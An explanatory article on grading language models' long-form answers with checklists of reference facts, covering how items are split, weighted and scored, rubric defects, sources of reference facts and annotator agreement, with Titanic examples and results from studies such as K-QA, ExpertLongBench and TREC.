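# Checklist-based evaluation of language model answers against reference facts: construction, weighting and annotator agreement

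## What a fact checklist is and what it measures

A fact checklist is a list of separate facts that a good answer to a question should state. The facts come from a trusted reference, often a reference answer, which experts accept as correct and use to grade other answers. For each fact, a grader decides whether the answer under test states it, omits it or contradicts it. Researchers use these checklists mainly to grade language models' paragraph-length answers, on subjects from web searches to medical advice.

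Answers of that length are hard to grade because many wordings are correct. One answer to "What happened to the Titanic?" may report that the ship sank early on 15 April, another that the liner went down in the small hours. Both are right, but they share almost no words. The older automatic measures, BLEU (made for machine translation) and ROUGE (made for summaries), count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text, so a correct answer can score low because it is worded differently. They also barely penalise a serious error, since "about 150 people died" differs from "about 1,500 people died" in one word out of four. *FAIR-RAG* (2025), which describes a system that looks up documents before answering, adds a language model's judgement to word matching because word matching penalises both different wording and extra detail.

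In *RECOM* (2026), which used Reddit questions, five models scored between 21.09% and 22.63% on BLEU-1, the single-word version of BLEU. Answers paired with the wrong questions scored between 15.55% and 17.55%. Word overlap therefore distinguished real answers from random ones, but it hardly separated the models, and the leader changed from one variant of the measure to the next. The five models may have been about equally good, so the narrow spread is weaker evidence against the measure than the changing order.

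Asking a person for one overall mark avoids the wording problem, but the mark doesn't show what was wrong with the answer. Ellen Voorhees's 2003 paper *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* reported a trial at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with 25 questions and eight sets of system answers. Two assessors first marked every answer from 0 to 10 for content and for organisation. They ranked the eight systems in noticeably different orders, largely because they understood "organisation" differently. When they instead checked answers against lists of facts, with an adjustment for length, their rankings differed only in the order of two systems with nearly equal scores. Eight systems is a small sample, but this closer agreement is the basic argument for checklists.

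The trial prepared for the question answering track of TREC, NIST's series of public comparisons of search systems. NIST's *Overview* of the 2003 track lists "definition questions" alongside questions with short answers and questions that call for a list. Voorhees had designed the fact lists for the definition questions. A year later Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published the pyramid method, which applies a similar idea to summaries. Annotators identify units of content in several human-written summaries, and units that appear in more of the summaries count for more. For two decades both methods needed a great deal of human labour. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) used a language model for both steps of the TREC procedure, writing the lists and checking answers against them.

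### Items, verdicts, weights and the score

Each entry in a checklist is called an item. Retrieval research calls it a nugget, which Voorhees defined as a fact that an assessor can judge as either present in an answer or absent from it. The decision on one item for one answer is called a verdict. The possible verdicts are "stated", "partly stated", "not stated" and "contradicted", though few studies use all four. Pradeep and colleagues do not use "contradicted". *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024), a set of patients' questions with answers by physicians, uses "contradicted" but not "partly stated".

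A human annotator or a language model (called the judge) gives the verdicts by comparing meaning. Pradeep and colleagues point out that an answer can contain an item without sharing a single word with it. Comparing meaning allows the checklist to handle paraphrase, but it relies on whoever gives the verdict understanding both texts.

Each item also has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. With *n* items, the general score is

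$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of item *i* and $v_i$ is its verdict as a number, usually 1 for stated and 0 for not stated. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, use exactly this formula, with 0.5 for a partly stated item. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so that a question with five items and a question with twenty are on the same scale. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) reaches the same result by choosing weights that already add up to 1.

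Several familiar measures are special cases of *S*. If all the weights are equal, *S* is the share of items that the answer states. If essential items weigh 1 and optional items weigh 0, *S* is the share of essential items that the answer states, which Manes and colleagues call comprehensiveness. Some general grading schemes also allow negative weights. In *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for such schemes, each listed fault found in an answer subtracts points, and only the positive weights count toward the maximum score.

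The example of the Titanic shows the parts at work. Suppose that a reference answer yields these five items:

1. The Titanic struck an iceberg on 14 April 1912.
2. It sank early on 15 April.
3. About 1,500 people died.
4. The lifeboats had room for about half of those aboard.
5. A Belfast shipyard built it.

Answer A states only the first three. Answer B describes the collision, the sinking, the shortage of lifeboats and the Belfast shipyard, but gives the number of deaths as 150.

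| Item | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Iceberg, 14 April 1912 | stated | stated |
| 2. Sank early on 15 April | stated | stated |
| 3. About 1,500 deaths | stated | contradicted |
| 4. Lifeboats for about half | not stated | stated |
| 5. Built in Belfast | not stated | stated |

A short answer with no errors can score higher or lower than one that covers more facts but gets a death toll wrong by a factor of ten. The result depends on the weights and on whether the scoring penalizes a contradiction more than an omission.

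The formula also assumes that each fact contributes independently to the total. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes this about weighted sums of grading criteria in general. Facts in an answer often depend on one another, however. An answer that mentioned the lifeboats and the shipyard but never said that the ship sank would be useless to someone who asked what happened, yet it would still earn credit for items 4 and 5.

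Annotators can disagree about verdicts. If an answer says only that "many hundreds drowned", one annotator may judge item 3 partly stated and another not stated. Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two methods rank the same systems or answers, on a scale from -1 to 1.

### Completeness and factual accuracy

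The score *S* measures completeness, also called recall, which is the share of the reference facts that an answer states. Pradeep and colleagues say that their scores measure only completeness, and not factual accuracy, which is freedom from false statements.

Voorhees wanted to measure both how many of the listed facts an answer contained and what share of the answer's facts were on the list. The first was straightforward. The second required counting every fact in the answer, listed or not, which assessors found unworkable. As an example, she asks how many concepts are in a fragment about Christopher Reeve, "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". Measuring completeness alone was not enough, because a system could get a perfect score on every question by returning its entire document collection. Voorhees settled for a penalty on length, which discourages padding but doesn't measure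 whether the extra text is true.

A verdict of "contradicted" lets a checklist catch some false claims, those that conflict with an item on the list. In one case from *K-QA*, the physician's answer warned that taking Buspar and Zoloft together may raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. A model's answer claimed that the two drugs had no known major interactions, which counted as an error because the warning was on the list.

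Errors that no checklist item covers do not affect the score. Suppose Answer A added that the Titanic was bound for Boston. The ship was bound for New York, but none of the five items concerns its destination, so the five verdicts and any score computed from them would stay the same. The "hallucination rate" that Manes and colleagues use counts only contradicted items, meaning conflicts with the physician's own statements. A wrong dose for a drug that the physician never mentioned would not change it, although they write that the rate discourages false medical statements of any sort. They acknowledge that an empty answer gets a perfect result.

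A completeness score may barely change when an answer gets a listed fact wrong. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) took model-written answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model falsify the most important fact in each answer. They graded the original and altered answers with fact lists in which every item counted equally. The average score fell from 24.35% to 23.23% on open-ended questions and from 27.71% to 23.49% on questions with a single correct answer.

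The drops were small partly because the lists for open-ended questions had about 24 items on average, so one changed verdict could move a score by only about four points. Some altered answers also still contained the correct fact further down. One, for example, called Geronimo a leader of the Sioux and then placed him in a band of the Chiricahua Apache. The experiment therefore somewhat understates how much an error would lower the score if the rest of the answer did not contradict it. Even so, a score without a penalty for contradiction treats a falsehood exactly like an omission.

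### Claim-splitting methods and general rubrics

Another family of methods starts from the answer instead of the reference. The best known is FActScore. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes this method and rebuilds it with openly available models. A language model splits the answer into short claims that each contain one piece of information. A second step checks each claim against a trusted source such as Wikipedia, and the score is the share of claims that the source supports.

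This would catch the voyage to Boston if the source mentions the destination. Unlike a checklist, however, it doesn't catch omissions. An answer consisting only of the sentence "A Belfast shipyard built the Titanic" would score 100%, although it says nothing about what happened to the ship. Wanner and colleagues describe the underlying difference as one of scope, since one fact list serves for every answer to a question, while the grader has to extract claims afresh from each answer.

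The same model can get very different scores on the two measures. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) reports both for six models on three sets of questions. On one set, LongForm, the evidence supported 33.4% of the claims made by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but its answers covered only 7.2% of the reference facts. On another, LongFact, coverage was higher than support, with 42.6% of facts covered and 38.6% of claims supported. The retrieved documents neither supported nor contradicted the largest group of claims, so the low support figures do not mean that most claims were false. The support score, too, depends on how much the source contains.

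Fact checklists are a kind of rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing what a model produces. It sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. By this scheme, most fact checklists are atomic, or nearly so if they allow partial credit. Their criteria all concern facts, while rubrics in general can also cover whether an answer is polite, short enough or safe to act on.

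*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants that talk to patients, has graders score whole conversations from 1 to 5 on matters such as safety and triage (how urgently the patient needs care), rather than compare statements with a reference. A routine conversation that gives the assistant little chance to show its skill gets a 4 by default, and certain serious failures force a 1 regardless of the rest. Two graders who agree on whether an answer gives the right date may still disagree on whether a conversation deserves a 3 or a 4, so results from such rubrics, including those on agreement between graders, do not carry over to fact lists without further evidence.

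Some researchers also use the word "checklist" for yes-or-no items written from the question alone. Yu and colleagues compared their method with a checklist of this type and objected that such items cannot show whether an answer fits the source material. For the Titanic, one such item might be "gives the number of deaths". Answer B would pass it with its figure of 150, and would fail only if the item included the figure from the reference.

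## Turning a reference answer into checkable facts

Researchers build fact checklists in two main ways. Some split a reference answer into separate statements, which gives each question its own list. Others use one set of headings for a whole type of task, such as summarising lawsuits, and extract the facts that fit each heading from every reference.

### Splitting the answer

Manes and colleagues split reference answers into checkable facts when they built K-QA in 2024. The questions came from patients' chats on K Health, an online medical service. Six K Health physicians answered 201 of the questions in plain language, and another physician reviewed the answers. The writers had unlimited time and could consult medical reference works, but not language models. The work took about 400 hours and cost about $26,000, or about two hours and $130 per answer.

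Six other doctors then split the answers into lists of statements. GPT-4 was given a few worked examples and proposed statements for each answer. The doctors checked each proposal against the physician's text, accepted, reworded or deleted it, and added anything GPT-4 had missed. They made such changes for 6.86% of the proposed statements and ended with 1,589, about 7.9 per answer. Splitting the answers took about 30 hours and cost about $2,000. The same doctors later marked each statement as essential or optional.

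Writing the answers therefore took about thirteen times as much work as splitting them, so a better splitting tool would save little of the total work. The low rate of corrections suggests that GPT-4 split the answers well, although the doctors saw its proposals before forming their own, and people tend to accept a plausible draft. Doctors who split the same answers from scratch might have produced a rather different list.

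*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out that splitting a text into separate claims can add information the text never claimed or leave out claims it did make. In a checklist, an added fact penalises every answer that agrees with the reference, and no answer gets credit for including a fact that was left out. *DecMetrics* (2025) proposes an automatic test for omissions. It puts the separate statements back together, and a language model estimates how likely they are to support the whole original text.

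### Filling in fixed headings

*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed headings for 11 types of professional writing in nine fields, including law, medicine and chemistry. For each type, specialists wrote the headings or helped refine an established scheme. The number of headings ranges from 5 for protein descriptions to 41 for statements of fact in child welfare cases. Summaries of civil rights lawsuits have 26, including the filing date, the remedy sought, the judge's name and the terms of any settlement. Those 26 took about 11 hours to design and are used for every lawsuit, although many apply only to some cases.

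A checklist heading such as "filing date" doesn't give the correct date, so CLEAR, the grading method in ExpertLongBench, takes it from an expert's summary. GPT-4o goes through that summary one heading at a time and extracts the relevant information, or enters "N/A" if it finds none. For a lawsuit by immigration detainees over COVID-19 conditions, it entered 20 April 2020 as the filing date and Vince Chhabria as the judge. Qwen2.5-72B, a cheaper model that anyone can download, then does the same for the summary under test, and GPT-4o compares the two entries under each heading.

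This comparison runs in both directions. Let $R_i$ be the reference's entry under heading *i* and $A_i$ the entry from the answer under test, and let $A_i \subseteq R_i$ mean that the reference's entry contains everything in the answer's entry. With *n* headings,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[A_i \subseteq R_i], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[R_i \subseteq A_i]$$

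where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the plaintiffs sought an injunction and attorney fees, a summary that mentions only the injunction passes this heading for precision but fails it for recall. One that mentions both but wrongly adds damages passes for recall and fails for precision. Ruan and colleagues also report an accuracy figure, which counts only the headings that pass for both precision and recall.

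Each comparison is all or nothing. In one example from the judge's instructions, a case has 17 court decrees and the answer gives only 15 of the 17 dates, so the correct verdict is "No".

This strictness helps explain the low scores. The best of 11 models had an average F1 of 26.8%, although the models wrote something relevant to more than two thirds of the headings. On lawsuit summaries, GPT-4o-mini filled 96% of the headings but scored 16.5%. That gap comes partly from false or missing information and partly from long entries that were nearly right.

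Models also scored poorly because the usual prompt describes each task only in general terms, without specifying what the specialists wanted. When Ruan and colleagues added the full list of 41 headings to the prompt for statements of fact, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 6.2% to 32.5% and that of Gemini-2.0-Flash, a Google model, from 7.9% to 28.6%. A model can therefore score low on completeness because it included different content from what the specialists wanted, as well as because it lacked the facts.

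The method depends on accurate extraction, which Ruan and colleagues checked on lawsuit summaries and clinical notes. A human annotator found that the source text failed to support essentially none of the legal entries and about 5% of the clinical ones. Two language models then assessed whether each entry captured all the important information under its heading, and both judged 90.3% of the legal entries and 94.3% of the clinical ones complete.

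These last figures are probably too high. The two models were told to pass any "N/A" entry, so if GPT-4o missed a settlement and entered "N/A", the error counted as a success. One of the two, Claude-3.7-Sonnet, approved nearly everything in a different check of extraction, so Ruan and colleagues dropped it from that check.

GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash judged the same entries to test the comparison step. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was high: 0.81 for lawsuit summaries, 0.85 for proteins, 0.87 for clinical notes and 0.89 for molecules. But both judges were language models and may make the same mistakes. Cheaper judges did less well on the hardest material. Qwen2.5-72B's scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with GPT-4o's across the tasks, but only 0.70 on statements of fact.

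In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) reused the 26 legal headings but changed the scoring. They found that 76% of the entries held several values, such as dates or parties, so they matched the values one by one. Under their rule, an answer with 15 of 17 dates and no wrong ones would earn about 0.94 for that heading instead of zero. However, the final score pools the values, so a heading with 17 dates counts far more than a heading with one judge.

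Dou and colleagues also counted the facts that fitted none of the 26 headings, such as "The case is closed". Of the expert summaries, 78% contained such facts, with an average of 6.8, and these made up about a tenth of the text. They were scored separately. The best model scored 59.1% on the headings, while the highest score on the leftover facts was 17.3%. The two scores are hard to compare because the models had the headings in their instructions but had to guess the rest. Still, splitting a reference answer into facts picks up whatever its writer chose to include, while a list of headings covers only what its designers foresaw.

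### How much to put in one item

Most guidance asks for one fact per item, but researchers disagree about what counts as one fact. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) calls the definition contentious and sets four conditions. A single claim should have no simpler parts, keep enough detail to match the original, be checkable, and make sense without the surrounding text. These conditions can conflict, because the simplest claims often lack the detail needed to check them.

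*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the statement that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments, to illustrate the conflict between keeping a claim whole and splitting it. If a grader treats the statement as one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim false even though the population figure is right. If the grader splits off the year and the exclusion, the remaining claim that France has 64.5 million people lacks the conditions that make it true. *TriQua* checks the claim with its conditions attached but scores each part separately, so an answer with the wrong year loses one point out of three.

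The same choice affects a checklist. Suppose a reference answer contains the sentence "The Titanic struck an iceberg late on 14 April 1912 and sank early on 15 April, and about 1,500 people died." Answer C says the Titanic hit an iceberg and sank, and about 1,500 people died. Answer D says it hit an iceberg late on 14 April 1912 and sank early the next morning, but omits the number of deaths. The table shows how both answers are graded when the sentence is split into two items and when it is split into five.

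| Split | Item | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two items | The Titanic struck an iceberg late on 14 April 1912 and sank early on 15 April. | not stated | stated |
| Two items | About 1,500 people died on the Titanic. | stated | not stated |
| Five items | The Titanic struck an iceberg. | stated | stated |
| Five items | The collision happened late on 14 April 1912. | not stated | stated |
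| Five items | The Titanic sank. | stated | stated |
| Five items | The Titanic sank early on 15 April 1912. | not stated | stated |
| Five items | About 1,500 people died on the Titanic. | stated | not stated |

With two items of equal weight, both answers score 50%. With five, Answer C scores 60% and Answer D scores 80%. If the grader gives half credit for a partly stated item, Answer C rises to 75% on the two-item list and overtakes Answer D. The scores change even though the reference, the answers and the facts stay the same. The five-item list gives the dates two points and the deaths one, so the way a builder divides a sentence implicitly weights its facts.

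In K-QA, one of the worked examples given to GPT-4 concerns drugs for a bowel disease during pregnancy. It puts three immune-suppressing drugs into one statement but gives four antibody drugs separate statements that repeat the same warning. These four statements make up nearly half of the example's nine, although the physician covered the four drugs in one sentence.

Some evidence suggests that smaller units match human scoring better. Liu and colleagues used 157 ChatGPT-written biographies in which human annotators had marked each fact as supported or unsupported. Scores that counted each condition separately came closer to the human scores than scores that passed or failed whole claims. The improvement over VeriScore, an existing method that keeps the conditions inside the claim, was small. For the main model tested, the correlation with human scores was 0.893, against 0.878 for VeriScore.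 Each human score was itself the share of small facts marked as supported, which favours any method that also counts small facts. The tests also scored claims taken from the answers, so they do not show how best to split facts taken from a reference.

### Items that make sense alone

Graders usually see one item at a time, so each item needs to make sense on its own. Two of the five Titanic items in the previous section, "It sank early on 15 April" and "A Belfast shipyard built it", do not name the ship. The statements that GPT-4 received as examples for K-QA have the same fault. One begins "These antibodies", and only the statements around it show which antibodies these are.

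An item should also contain the correct answer. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends, for example, listing the names of the 2023 Nobel laureates in physics instead of leaving graders to look them up. Manes and colleagues ask for both the generic and the trade name of a drug, which helps a grader recognise it under either name.

Too much context in a statement is also a problem. In an example from K-QA's guidelines, a young adult who is flying to Brazil next month asks which vaccines to get. Manes and colleagues reject a statement that begins "Since you are traveling to Brazil next month", because the date is irrelevant to the advice. An answer that recommends the right vaccines without mentioning the date could fail to match that statement.

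### Alternatives, conditions and lists

Splitting some facts into separate items changes their meaning. A physician in K-QA recommended treating high blood pressure in diabetic patients with ACE inhibitors or ARBs, two types of drug that doctors should not combine. If the list has one item for each drug, an answer that correctly recommends ACE inhibitors alone scores one out of two, while an answer that wrongly recommends taking both scores two out of two. The guidelines therefore put the choice into a single item that says to use either ACE inhibitors or ARBs, but not both.

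Manes and colleagues gave GPT-4 a different rule, which was to write a separate claim for each option when only one may apply. However, the sample wording that follows this rule in their prompt keeps both options in one sentence. The doctors had to catch any dangerous splits that resulted.

Conditions raise a similar problem. When a physician writes that a patient may need medication if lifestyle changes do not lower blood pressure enough, the statement should stay whole. Without the condition, it becomes a claim that the patient needs medication, which the physician did not make.

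How a list should be split into checklist items depends on whether the reader needs every entry. The guidelines make yellow fever and typhoid vaccination separate items because a traveller to Brazil needs both. They put a list of suggestions for a weekly menu into one optional item because the reader doesn't need any particular dish. A rule of one fact per item would treat the vaccines and the dishes alike, so whoever builds the checklist has to know the subject.

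### Overlap and length

If two checklist items cover the same fact, an answer gains or loses credit twice for one statement. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of how well models know Saudi dialect and culture, requires that no two criteria overlap and that together they cover the whole correct answer. Its rubrics also assess communication quality, but the rule suits lists of facts equally well.

Checklist items can overlap when builders add context to make each one stand alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the footballer Ronaldo won two trophies with the Brazilian club Corinthians. Their program extracts one claim for each trophy and attaches the club to both, which makes four scored parts from three pieces of information. An answer with the wrong club but the right trophies would score two out of four if the club counted twice and two out of three if it counted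 once. Removing such duplicates brought their scores closer to human scores.

Items can also depend on each other without repeating each other. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) suggests removing one of the two items and checking whether the list still evaluates the same things. By this test, "The Titanic sank" belongs on the list with "The Titanic sank early on 15 April 1912", because without it an answer that omits only the date would score the same as one that omits the sinking. The dependence still affects the score, since an answer that never mentions the sinking fails both items.

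Checklists have no standard length. *RubricBench* (2026) limits its general rubrics to between 2 and 10 yes-or-no items, which annotators write from the task alone. K-QA averages about 8 items, and ExpertLongBench has up to 41. A longer checklist covers more of the reference, but if all items have equal weight, each one counts for less, as in the experiment by Wanner and colleagues with falsified answers.

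Some builders also choose items by difficulty. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* suggests as a rule of thumb that a model should fail about half of the items, which makes it easier to tell strong models apart. The rule would be poor for measuring completeness, because a checklist without the easy facts no longer measures how much of the reference an answer covers.

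Breaking criteria into a list may not help if the judge still gives one overall mark. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five language models general rubrics, first as ordinary text and then as lists of smaller criteria. With the lists, agreement between the models, measured with a statistic similar to kappa, fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556 on news summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 on medical conversations. Han and Kim also cite earlier work in which judging each criterion in a separate request tended to improve agreement with humans, while more complex rubrics reduced it. Fact checklists normally ask for a verdict on each item, so these small declines may not apply to them.

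### Nine defects and an attempt to detect them

Language models can write the headings or criteria too, but Ruan and colleagues found many faults in those GPT-4o wrote. For lawsuit summaries, it produced 20 headings, compared with the specialists' 26. They judged 6 of the 20 subjective, 5 unsuitable or redundant, and 3 too broad. One heading covered whether a legal expert had reviewed the summary, which a reader can't tell from the text. For molecules, GPT-4o left out two chemical properties that the specialists had included. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

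Aich and colleagues have since catalogued such faults. Three experts criticised rubrics in their own words, GPT-5.2 grouped the criticisms into possible categories, and the experts revised the categories over four rounds. They covered 85 rubrics in all and arrived at nine defects. The table gives each defect with an example of how it might appear in a Titanic checklist.

| Defect | Meaning | Possible form in a Titanic checklist |
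|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Words of judgement with no objective standard | "Gives a good account of the disaster" |
| Ungrounded verification | Asks for a check but supplies no correct value or method | "Gives the correct number of deaths" |
| Non-atomic item | Joins requirements that deserve separate verdicts | "Gives the date, the cause and the number of deaths" |
| Missing criteria | No item covers something the task requires | No item says that the ship sank |
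| Rigidity | Demands more than the task does | "Writes the date as 15/04/1912" |
| Redundancy | Rewards the same thing twice | "About 1,500 people died" and "The death toll was around 1,500" |
| Hackability | Gives full marks for surface features | "Includes at least ten figures" |
| Misalignment | Grades the wrong thing | "Describes the 1997 film" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Lets minor items make up for a major failure | The shipyard counts more than the sinking |

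They then tested whether a program could identify the defects. They took 60 expert-written rubrics for practical tasks, half for professional work such as reports and half for command-line work. These were task rubrics, not lists of facts from a reference answer. A language model or a simple program introduced one of the first eight defects in the table into each copy, for example by merging criteria, deleting them or making their wording vague. With different amounts of damage, this gave 720 versions.

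GPT-5.5 helped compute 17 measurements for each rubric, which Aich and colleagues call quality signals. For one signal, the model played five specialists who voted on whether each criterion was essential. Other signals measured how closely the criteria matched the task's aims and how similar they were to each other. A simple statistical classifier then used the changes in these signals to identify the defect. It was right for 75.0% of the versions in which half the criteria were damaged, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, which was given only the task and the rubric, identified the defect correctly 56.7% of the time.

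That comparison favours the classifier, which had learned from other damaged rubrics and worked from the difference between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original. Someone checking a new checklist would not have that original. The language model had neither advantage, and its test included the undamaged rubrics, for which the right answer was "none". It recognised only 18% of these as sound, and it missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification, the defect in which the correct value is missing. The classifier mostly confused neighbouring defects, such as subjective language with ungrounded verification. When Aich and colleagues merged the two most confused pairs, its accuracy rose to 89.4%.

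The ninth defect, miscalibrated weighting, needed a separate test because it leaves the wording unchanged. Adding it lowered the classifier's accuracy to 72.0%. Some of the undamaged expert rubrics already had this defect.

One of the signals, the average relevance of criteria to the task, was misleading when criteria were bundled. It rose when Aich and colleagues merged pairs of criteria, and rose further as they merged more. A merged criterion looks more relevant because it touches on more of the task, but its parts can no longer be judged separately. The same could happen with fact lists, since a program that generated several lists and kept the one with the highest average relevance would tend to choose bundled items. Aich and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of items alongside any such average.

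## Choosing the source of the reference facts

A checklist made from a poor reference will be poor even if the reference is split into facts carefully. Suppose one historian answers the Titanic question with the five facts listed earlier: the iceberg, the sinking, the deaths, the lifeboats and the Belfast shipyard. Another covers the iceberg, the sinking and the deaths, then describes how the liner Carpathia rescued about 700 survivors and how safety rules changed afterwards. Both answers are accurate and useful, but each scores only 60% on a checklist made from the other because the historians chose different facts.

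A reference can also be wrong or go out of date, and then the checklist penalises correct answers. For example, a reference written in 1984 could correctly include the claim that nobody had found the wreck of the Titanic, but a search team found it the next year.

Experts also omit important information from their answers. In *OLAPH* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), three hospital doctors compared the physicians' answers in K-QA with GPT-4's answers to the same questions, and judged that the physicians omitted important information more often.

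Checklist builders have tried to avoid these problems by pooling several answers, taking facts from source documents, and having a model write the reference.

### Pooling several answers

*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pools answers to build FactRBench, a test with 1,096 questions. Of these, 447 come from four moderated Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics. Each has at least two answers with more than 35 upvotes, and 2.83 on average. The other 649 questions come from people's conversations with chatbots and had no human answers, so four language models answered them. GPT-4o and a human check first removed questions with too many acceptable answers for any pool to cover, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo.

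A program called VeriFact then split the answers into facts and repaired those that had lost their context. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but an older splitting method left out the condition. VeriFact then searched Google for evidence on each fact, and a language model labelled the fact supported, contradicted or undecided. Only supported facts from the four models' answers entered the pool.

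A builder who checked the facts before repairing them would accept too many. In a separate test, human annotators repaired incomplete facts, and 24.9% of the repaired facts received a different label. The number of supported facts fell sharply.

Between 15% and 22% of the facts from each model failed the check. About 71 per answer passed, so four answers would give nearly 300 facts, including repeats. The Reddit figures are less clear because the main text reports about 64 reference facts per answer, while an appendix reports 64 extracted facts and only 44 reference facts. The figure of 44 suggests that the Reddit facts went through the same check and that nearly a third failed.

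Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured the precision and recall of twelve models. Precision is the share of an answer's facts that stored web pages support, and recall is the share of the pooled facts that the answer includes. The table gives the results for the four contributing models and four others.

| Model | Contributed to the model pool | Precision, all questions (%) | Recall, model pool (%) | Recall, Reddit pool (%) |
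|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 83.3 | 77.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | yes | 83.0 | 70.7 | 17.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 80.1 | 69.4 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 76.5 | 68.4 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 123B | no | 82.2 | 67.3 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | no | 82.1 | 64.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | no | 82.8 | 62.8 | 16.9 |
| Mistral 24B | no | 80.3 | 61.5 | 17.5 |

Larger models in the same family generally had higher precision and recall, but high precision didn't guarantee high recall. For example, when asked why English was not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B confirmed that it was not but gave no reasons, scoring 100% for precision and 33.7% for recall.

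Recall across the twelve models ranged from 52% to 77% on the model pool and from 13% to 18% on the Reddit pool. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater variety of human answers. If so, recall on the model pool partly measures how much language models resemble one another.

They also warn that the contributing models' recall may be too high, because part of the pool came from those models' own answers. The rankings are consistent with this, since the four contributors took the top four places on the model pool but came first, fifth, seventh and ninth on the Reddit pool. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the two pools cover different questions and the Reddit scores are close together.

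Pooling also doesn't determine how many facts a good answer needs. Some earlier work set the target at the median number of claims that a group of models made. Jafari and colleagues object that the right number depends on the question and the detail requested, and can't be inferred from how many claims models usually make. The size of the pool can be a poor target too, because few readers would want an answer that stated 300 facts.

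### Drawing facts from documents

Facts can instead come from documents that bear on the question, whether or not any answer mentions them. Pradeep and colleagues did this with a program called AutoNuggetizer for 301 queries from Bing's search logs. It works in three steps:

1. NIST assessors or a language-model tool called UMBRELA pick out the web passages that are at least related to the query.
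2. GPT-4o works through these passages, starting with an empty list. At each turn it returns a revised list of up to 30 facts, each 1 to 12 words long, with the most important first and no repeats.
3. GPT-4o labels each fact as essential or optional. The program sorts the list by importance and keeps the top 20.

With the limit of 30, a fact from a later passage may replace an earlier one, so the order of the passages could affect the list. GPT-4o is also instructed to prefer "more interesting information", which a good answer does not always need.

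NIST assessors made lists for some of the same queries in two other ways. For 20 queries, they read the relevant passages and wrote up to 20 facts themselves. For 36 others, they started from 30 facts that GPT-4o had drafted without importance labels, then added, deleted or combined facts while consulting the passages.

| Type of list | Assessor's time per query | Queries | Average items | Average items in the automatic lists for the same queries |
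|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | about 2.5 hours | 20 | 13.7 | 18.7 |
| Human-edited | about 1 hour | 36 | 14.1 | 18.2 |
| Automatic | none | 301 | 18.7 | 18.7 |

At these rates, lists for all 301 queries would take about 750 hours to write by hand and about 300 hours to edit, on top of the work of finding relevant passages.

The automatic lists average close to their limit of 20 items. Assessors who wrote their own lists had the same limit but usually wrote far fewer items. The length of an automatic list may therefore depend more on the limit than on the subject.

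Longer lists may in turn favour longer answers. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), by a team that entered seven systems in this year's TREC comparison, reports the rank correlation between an answer's length and its score. The correlation averaged 0.42 on 17 topics with human rubrics and 0.72 on 25 topics with automatic lists. The lists may not be the cause of this difference, because the topics also differed and answer length depends partly on how each system works.

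Editing changed the substance of the lists. For a query about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, the automatic list included a general item on capturing and selling slaves to Europeans, while the edited list had separate items for selling war captives, criminals and debtors. Assessors also spent an hour on each query, which suggests that they didn't simply approve the draft. Still, Pradeep and colleagues think the draft may have anchored the assessors, which would make the edited lists more similar to the automatic ones than lists written from scratch would be.

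NIST continued to use edited lists the following year. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), assessors could reword facts, split complex ones and change their importance. They also matched each fact to a part of the question, and added a new part when a group of facts did not fit any existing part.

Jafari and colleagues' program extracts facts from each passage separately instead of keeping a running list. It then groups near-duplicates and keeps one fact from each group. Later passages therefore can't push out earlier facts, but the list's quality depends on how well the program groups the facts. The lists are short, averaging 7.4 to 11.4 facts on the three sets of questions.

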